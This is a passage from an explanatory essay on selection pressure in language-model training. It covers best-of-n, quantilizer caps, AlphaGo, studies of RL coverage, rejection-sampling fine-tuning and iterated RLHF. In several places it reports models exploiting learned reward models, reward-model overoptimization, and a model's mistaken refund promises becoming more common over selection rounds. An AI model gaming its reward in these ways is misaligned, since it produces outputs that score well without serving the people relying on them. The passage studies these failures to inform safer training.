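The σ in the limit can be much larger than the standard deviation. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the base policy is right once in 1,000 attempts. The standard deviation is only 0.03, but with a perfect check, best-of-1,000 finds a right answer 63% of the time, a gain of about 20 standard deviations. This is consistent with the limit because the smallest σ that meets the sub-Gaussian condition is 0.27, which allows a gain of 1.0. Selection can therefore help a lot on problems where right answers are rare but easy to recognize.

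If extreme values are more common than in any normal distribution, the sub-Gaussian condition fails for every σ. If the tails shrink only exponentially, Mroueh's limit has an additional term proportional to the KL divergence, so the gain can grow in proportion to ln n. For an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of a million values is 13.4 above the average, compared with 4.9 for a normal distribution. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) develops bounds for cases where the sub-Gaussian condition fails.

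If the true values of proposals have even heavier tails, selection can gain much more. For example, if the chance that a proposal is worth more than x is 1/x³ (for x above 1), the best of 100 averages 6.3 and the best of a million averages 135. The values of research ideas may be distributed somewhat like this. These gains depend on whether the score distinguishes brilliant ideas from large errors, since heavy-tailed errors made selection worse in an earlier example.

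### AlphaGo's human-trained proposals

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, went well beyond the people it imitated. Silver, Huang and colleagues (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016) trained a network to imitate people, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the expert's move in 57% of new positions. They then improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

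For the score, the team trained a value network to predict the winner from a given position. Human games worked badly as training data because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, and the network memorized the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the improved copy play itself and took one position from each of 30 million games, which reduced the error on new positions to 0.234.

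AlphaGo chose its moves by running many simulations from the current position. Each simulation followed the moves with the highest sum of two numbers. One was the average value that earlier simulations had found after that move. The other was a bonus proportional to

(probability of the move under the imitator) / (1 + number of earlier visits).

AlphaGo evaluated the position at the end of this path by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a game played out from there by a faster, less accurate imitator. After the last simulation, it played the move the search had visited most often.

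The human-trained imitator worked better in this search than the stronger, self-trained copy. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. However, games played by the stronger copy were better training data for the value network.

The best player therefore isn't always the best source of proposals. Suppose one proposer's ideas have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and another's have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The second proposer is better if we draw only one idea. But if we draw 16 ideas from each and score them perfectly, the best one averages 3.5 for the first proposer and 2.9 for the second.

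The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. AlphaGo also beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, four games to one.

AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee astonished commentators. Google put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game. According to Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, the figure for move 37 came from AlphaGo's calculations, so it is a model's estimate of human play, which is hard to check for such a rare event. Lee's move shows that people sometimes find moves this unlikely.

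### Selecting at every move

Choosing a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes about 13 bits of selection (log2(10,000) ≈ 13.3). A system that drew moves at random from the imitator would need 10,000 draws on average to propose it. AlphaGo's search didn't draw moves this way, but its exploration bonus also delayed unlikely moves. If the imitator gives one move a probability of 50% and another 0.01%, and the search values them equally, it visits the first about 5,000 times before trying the second. If the rare move then turns out well, the search visits it more often because its average value is high. A Go program could also evaluate every legal move, since the board has only 361 points, but a language model could write too many different paragraphs to evaluate them all.

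Most of the advantage of selecting at every step comes from adding up many moderate improvements. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and their effects on the result are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The total effect then has a standard deviation of 10. With 10,000 draws, a system can choose either the best of 10,000 whole plans or the best of 100 options at each step.

| Use of the draws | Average gain |
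|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 whole plans | 39 |
| Best of 100 options at each of 100 steps | 251 |

The system would need more than 10^136 plans to gain 251 by selecting whole plans. If a perfect checker could judge each step of the 30-step proof, the imitator would need two attempts per step on average, or 60 in all, instead of a billion attempts at the whole proof.

This depends on being able to judge an unfinished attempt. In Go, a move that looks good at once may lose the game 50 moves later, so a system that scored only the immediate effect would often choose badly. AlphaGo's search looked ahead at likely replies, and its value network estimated who would win from the positions where the search stopped. For many tasks, nobody has a comparable score for partial work.

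In stepwise selection, the likelihood ratios of the steps multiply, which makes the method powerful but also weakens a quantilizer's guarantee. This did no harm in Go, where the worst possible result was a lost game.

### A score that didn't depend on human understanding

Unlike a move by Christiano's Arthur, a move by AlphaGo could score well even if nobody understood it, because the score predicted winning, which is defined by the rules of Go. Fan Hui said that move 37 "goes against all conventional teaching", so professional players might have rated it poorly when it was played.

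People can sometimes recognize a better move than the one they found. After an informal game against AlphaGo, Fan Hui preferred the reply the program had predicted over the one he had played. Selecting moves by predicted approval can therefore help a system play somewhat better than its overseer, but only as far as the overseer can recognize good moves.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version. Human games had been a useful source of moves for AlphaGo, but a program didn't need them to become stronger than any person. Without them, however, AlphaGo Zero had no base distribution of human play to which a cap on selection could apply.

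### Whether reinforcement learning takes language models further

AlphaGo Zero's success led many researchers to expect that language models would also discover new methods through reinforcement learning. For mathematics and code, this commonly means that the model generates answers, an automatic checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. If the training only makes existing abilities more reliable, selection from the original model could reach the same answers with enough samples, but if it creates new abilities, selection alone may be unable to match the trained model.

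*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the coverage of models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six sets of problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with images.

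They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on 821 similar problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Similar problems, 1 attempt | Similar problems, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

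Coverage fell most clearly after the longest training. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six trained models had slightly higher coverage than the original model on MATH-500 at k = 256, and three did on the similar problems. Their results therefore better support the claim that training added little coverage than the claim that it always reduced coverage.

The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 and the trained one solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of 51 programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the original had not solved.

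Part of the loss came from reduced variety. Making the trained model's answers as random as the original's raised its coverage slightly, but not to the original's level. Adding a small KL penalty during training didn't help and left coverage at k = 128 much lower.

Yue and colleagues attribute the difference from Go to the enormous number of possible texts. A language model can learn from rewards only because its earlier training already leads it to sensible answers. Answers very different from these are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training mostly reinforces what the model could already do. By contrast, imitating a stronger model raised coverage at every k they tested, because it gave the model new examples to learn from.

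### Right answers with wrong reasoning

One objection is that the original models may have guessed some of their correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had an 8-billion-parameter language model check each solution several times.

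The original model again caught up when only final answers were graded. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the original model's training data ended. The effect was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

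Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning, provided that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose a fifth of a model's solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed ones do so 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. Sound solutions earn 0.64 more than that and flawed ones 0.16 less, so training makes sound solutions more common. But the proof assumes the model already produces some sound solutions, so it doesn't show that training can create a kind of reasoning the model never had.

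Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading the original model's successful solutions to problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for five of the six they could judge on AIME 2024. These samples are small, but guessing also can't easily explain the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. However, Rao and colleagues found that answers reached after more attempts are more often false positives, which supports Wen and colleagues' concern.

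Their comparison is limited to one pair of models and to mathematics, and it relies on a language model to judge the reasoning, though the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand. They also cite AceReason-Nemotron's developers, who reported that reinforcement learning improved coverage up to k = 1,024 and that the lead persisted on recent programming problems. Other researchers suspect that earlier experiments stopped training too soon or trained on too narrow a range of subjects.

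*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues against Yue and colleagues' position. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) challenges the idea that rewarding right answers is enough to produce sound reasoning.

### What each side implies for selection alone

If Yue and colleagues are right, a system that only selects among the original model's answers can solve nearly every problem that reinforcement learning would teach the model to solve. But it needs many answers to choose from and a reliable way to check them. On the 821 test problems, a perfect selector with 256 answers per problem from the original model would have solved 69.1%, compared with 28.3% for a single answer from the model after 450 training steps.

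If Wen and colleagues are right, some of that coverage comes from flawed solutions that reach the correct final answer. Selection would then produce sound proofs for fewer problems than coverage measured by final answers suggests, and training may let a model solve some problems for which 1,024 draws contain no sound solution.

Neither set of experiments can show that the original model would never produce a particular solution. Suppose it finds a sound proof once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises this to once in 100. With 1,024 attempts, the original model finds the proof about 10% of the time and the trained model almost always does, so training appears to have created a new ability. A selection-only system with a perfect check could find the proof in about 10,000 draws, but it would need about that many again for every new problem of the same difficulty.

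## Training the proposer on its own selected outputs

Best-of-n needs n drafts for every answer. A developer can instead sample n drafts only during training, and fine-tune the model on the selected answers until a single draft is about as good as the best of n was. Developers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning, although the selection is often best-of-n. The fine-tuned model usually makes the proposals for the next round, so the base policy changes each round.

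### Two developers' versions of the loop

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used this method to train its chat models. The team trained five successive versions, V1 to V5, as annotators supplied new comparisons of answers. In each round, the team drew several answers to each prompt from the latest version, scored them with the best reward model so far, and fine-tuned on the top answer. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers, and the team fine-tuned the smaller models on its selected ones. After V4, the team followed this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

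Up to V3, each version learned only from answers by the version before it. V3 was better overall but worse at writing rhymes, and the team left the cause to later research. They then added the top answers from all earlier rounds to the training data. They report that this solved the problem but give no figures. Meta kept the method for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team typically drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round.

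DeepSeek selected most of its data by correctness instead of ranking, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained a model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It then sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt, kept the correct ones, and removed those whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read. Where no simple check existed, another language model compared the answer with a reference. This produced about 600,000 examples. DeepSeek added 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other tasks, fine-tuned on the whole set, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

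### How mild rounds add up

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that applying best-of-n to a model that already reproduces best-of-n is the same as applying best-of-n² to the original model. Each second-round draft is equivalent to the best of n original drafts, so the best of n second-round drafts is equivalent to the best of n² original drafts. If every round uses the same score and the model copies best-of-n perfectly, k rounds are equivalent to best-of-n^k.

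In the shop example, best-of-4 sent the refund promise 34% of the time. If the shop trains its model to reproduce those choices and then applies best-of-4 again, the promise goes out 81% of the time, the same rate as best-of-16 with the original model. A third round raises the rate to 99.9%.

The next table assumes continuous scores and best-of-10 in every round. It also assumes that one original draft in 10,000 contains a mistake that the reward model scores above everything else.

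| Rounds | Equivalent n (also the cap) | KL from the original model (nats) | Outputs with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 3.62 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 8.21 | 63% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10.51 | over 99.9% |

Each round has a cap of 10 and moves the model 1.40 nats from its predecessor. But the caps multiply across rounds, and the total KL divergence is larger than the sum of the rounds, reaching 10.5 nats after five rounds instead of 7.0. On the illustrative overoptimization curve used earlier, which peaked at n = 147, two rounds would give nearly the largest possible gain, and five would lose almost 40% of that gain.

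When the proposer is repeatedly trained on its own selected outputs, the compute needed for sampling does little to limit selection pressure. Choosing once among 100,000 drafts takes a lot of compute, but five rounds of best-of-10 can apply similar pressure with only 50 drafts per training prompt, plus the compute for fine-tuning.

BOND trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution directly, and Google DeepMind used it for its Gemma 1.1 models. The practical version repeatedly trains the model toward the best-of-2 distribution of a slowly updated copy of itself, so nobody has to choose n in advance. If the model matched each target perfectly, 17 rounds would select more strongly than best-of-100,000, so the selection pressure depends on when training stops. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the reward model's score and the KL divergence kept rising during training.

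If the score is fixed and the model copies the selected outputs perfectly, a series of small selection steps ends at the same distribution as one extreme selection, so gradual improvement does not by itself make the result safer. The advantage of working in rounds is that people can inspect the model and correct the score along the way.

A fixed pass/fail test doesn't compound in this way. Once a model has perfectly learned to produce only answers that pass, a second round with the same test changes nothing because every answer passes. The cap stays at 1/w, where w is the share of the original model's answers that passed. Repeating DeepSeek's correctness filter would therefore add less pressure than repeating Meta's ranking, unless the test became stricter.

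### Imperfect copying, human data and new scores

Real fine-tuning doesn't copy the selected distribution exactly. An answer with a probability of one in 100,000 will rarely appear among ten drafts, so it may never enter the training data. A model may also generalize too far. After training on refund promises for broken lamps, the shop's model might also promise refunds for late parcels, even if no selected reply did so. The cap of n^k is guaranteed only for a model that copies the selected distribution exactly.

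Mixing in human data slows the compounding. Suppose half of each training set is human data and half is best-of-10 answers from the current model. If the current model makes an action at most c times as likely as people do, a model that perfectly copies the mixture makes it at most 0.5 + 5c times as likely. Starting from a faithful imitator, this cap reaches about 3,500 after five rounds, compared with 100,000 without human data. The cap levels off only if selected answers make up less than 1/n of the data, which is a tenth here. If they make up 5%, the cap never exceeds 1.9.

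*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar loop, in which a user picks one of several generated images and the next model trains on the picks. If it trains on nothing else, the theory predicts that the average reward rises towards its maximum while the variation in reward disappears. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the remaining variation, so progress slows as the outputs become more alike. Mixing in real data can bound the model's KL divergence from that data. In an experiment with CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the researchers selected images by a classifier's confidence, and retraining amplified the classifier's biases.

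Retraining the reward model can also interrupt the compounding, because a mistake that ranked first in one round may rank low in the next, once annotators have seen it. With perfect copying, the cap of n^k still holds, since it does not depend on the score.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the annotators and supplied the true values. In each round, they labelled answers from the latest policy, trained a new and much smaller reward model, and optimized a 410-million-parameter language model against it. The gap between score and true value narrowed but never closed, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best.

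In the first round, true value fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the methods that restarted from the original imitator kept true value positive even at high divergence. Best-of-n normally moves the policy much less, since reaching 200 nats that way would take about 10^87 drafts.

Restarting from the original imitator in every round was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true value didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. A better reward model can't easily correct a policy that no longer produces good alternatives.

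Restarting doesn't undo earlier selection if the new model is trained on the selected answers. Meta's team also began each new version of Llama 2 from the base model, but they trained it on selected answers from earlier versions. The simulation used the earlier policies' answers only to train the reward model.

### Errors that pass the filter and become training data

When a system selects outputs only at the time of use, a false positive spoils one answer, but in this loop it also becomes a training example. A filter that checked only final answers would have kept every false positive that the mathematicians found in Rao and colleagues' study.

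Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse loops in which a model generates candidates, a verifier filters them, and the model trains on what passes. One of their examples is STaR, a method from 2022 that showed how a language model could improve its reasoning by training on its own filtered output. They describe a "contamination trap" that appears when a system is looking for new results. Let M be the share of candidates that are correct and new, U the share that are wrong, r the chance that a correct candidate passes, and δ the chance that a wrong one does. If new results are rare enough that a batch seldom repeats one, the ratio of wrong to correct additions is approximately

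δU / (rM).

As the system uses up the easy discoveries, M falls, but δ may stay the same. Suppose half of all candidates are wrong, and the verifier passes 1% of those and every correct candidate. If 10% of candidates are correct and new, about 5% of additions are wrong. That share rises to 33% if only 1% of candidates are correct and new, and to 83% if only 0.1% are. To keep the share at 10% in the last case, the verifier could pass only about one in 4,500 wrong candidates.

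This calculation counts each correct result once but each wrong one every time it passes. If a developer keeps every correct answer, including repeats, only about 1% of the training set in this example is wrong at any stage. The trap is therefore most serious in research, where repeats have no value, and in training programmes that drop each problem once the model has solved it.

Training on accepted errors can also make them more common. In the paper's simplified model of retraining, each round raises the probability of accepted results relative to others. If each round multiplies the ratio of an accepted error's probability to a correct alternative's by e (about 2.7), ten rounds multiply it by about 22,000. The system may then never find the correct alternative, even though the original model could have produced it.

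A penalty for diverging from a fixed base distribution prevents this. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, the model starts at the base, and the penalty has half the weight of the score. The likelihood ratio is then capped, with every probability staying within a factor of e², or about 7.4, of its base value, however many rounds follow. Avestimehr and colleagues caution that the penalty leaves accepted errors in the data. Their model also doesn't describe how a neural network's parameters change in training.

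DeepSeek's team designed its training to limit errors of this kind. They used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. The final stage ran for 1,700 training steps, and they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because they found that longer use could lead to the same exploitation.

### Whether the proposals are still human-like

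WebGPT's proposals could reasonably be called imitations of people, because they came from a model trained on human text and then on human demonstrations. Later methods rely less on demonstrations. In *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models, Lambert describes model-written answers as the dominant source of data even for the first stage of fine-tuning. Developers still need people for unfamiliar tasks, such as some healthcare and legal work. He presents rejection sampling as a simple way to start, before reinforcement learning replaces it.

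DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, was not fine-tuned on demonstrations because the team thought human patterns of reasoning might limit what it could discover. They rewarded only correct answers and the required format, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training included a small KL penalty, but the team replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so over 10,400 steps the penalty could slow the model's drift from its starting point but couldn't keep it nearby.

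R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To prepare training data for R1, annotators rewrote some of this reasoning in a natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote more in the same style. R1 therefore uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the conversational style was largely engineered and may lead users to trust the model too much. Human-sounding reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a person would have reasoned or acted the same way.

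Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, the original models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. The original and trained models can still behave very differently. If training raises an action's probability from one in a million to one in two, the original model could already have produced that action, but the trained model is 500,000 times as likely to.

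Given these published methods, there is little reason to treat proposals from frontier models in late 2026 as samples of what people would do, so a cap on selection no longer limits the risk relative to human behaviour. A developer would need to measure how often the trained model causes harm without selection and apply the cap to that rate. The developer could instead draw proposals from an earlier version trained only on human data, but would probably lose some capability.

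Even a model trained only to predict material from the web now learns partly from AI-generated material. Ferbach and colleagues note that LAION-5B, a large collection of web images used for training, already contains generated images. Another collection, JourneyDB, includes images that users of the image generator Midjourney chose from sets of four. People's choices among generated images therefore influence a model trained on such data before anyone selects from its own outputs.
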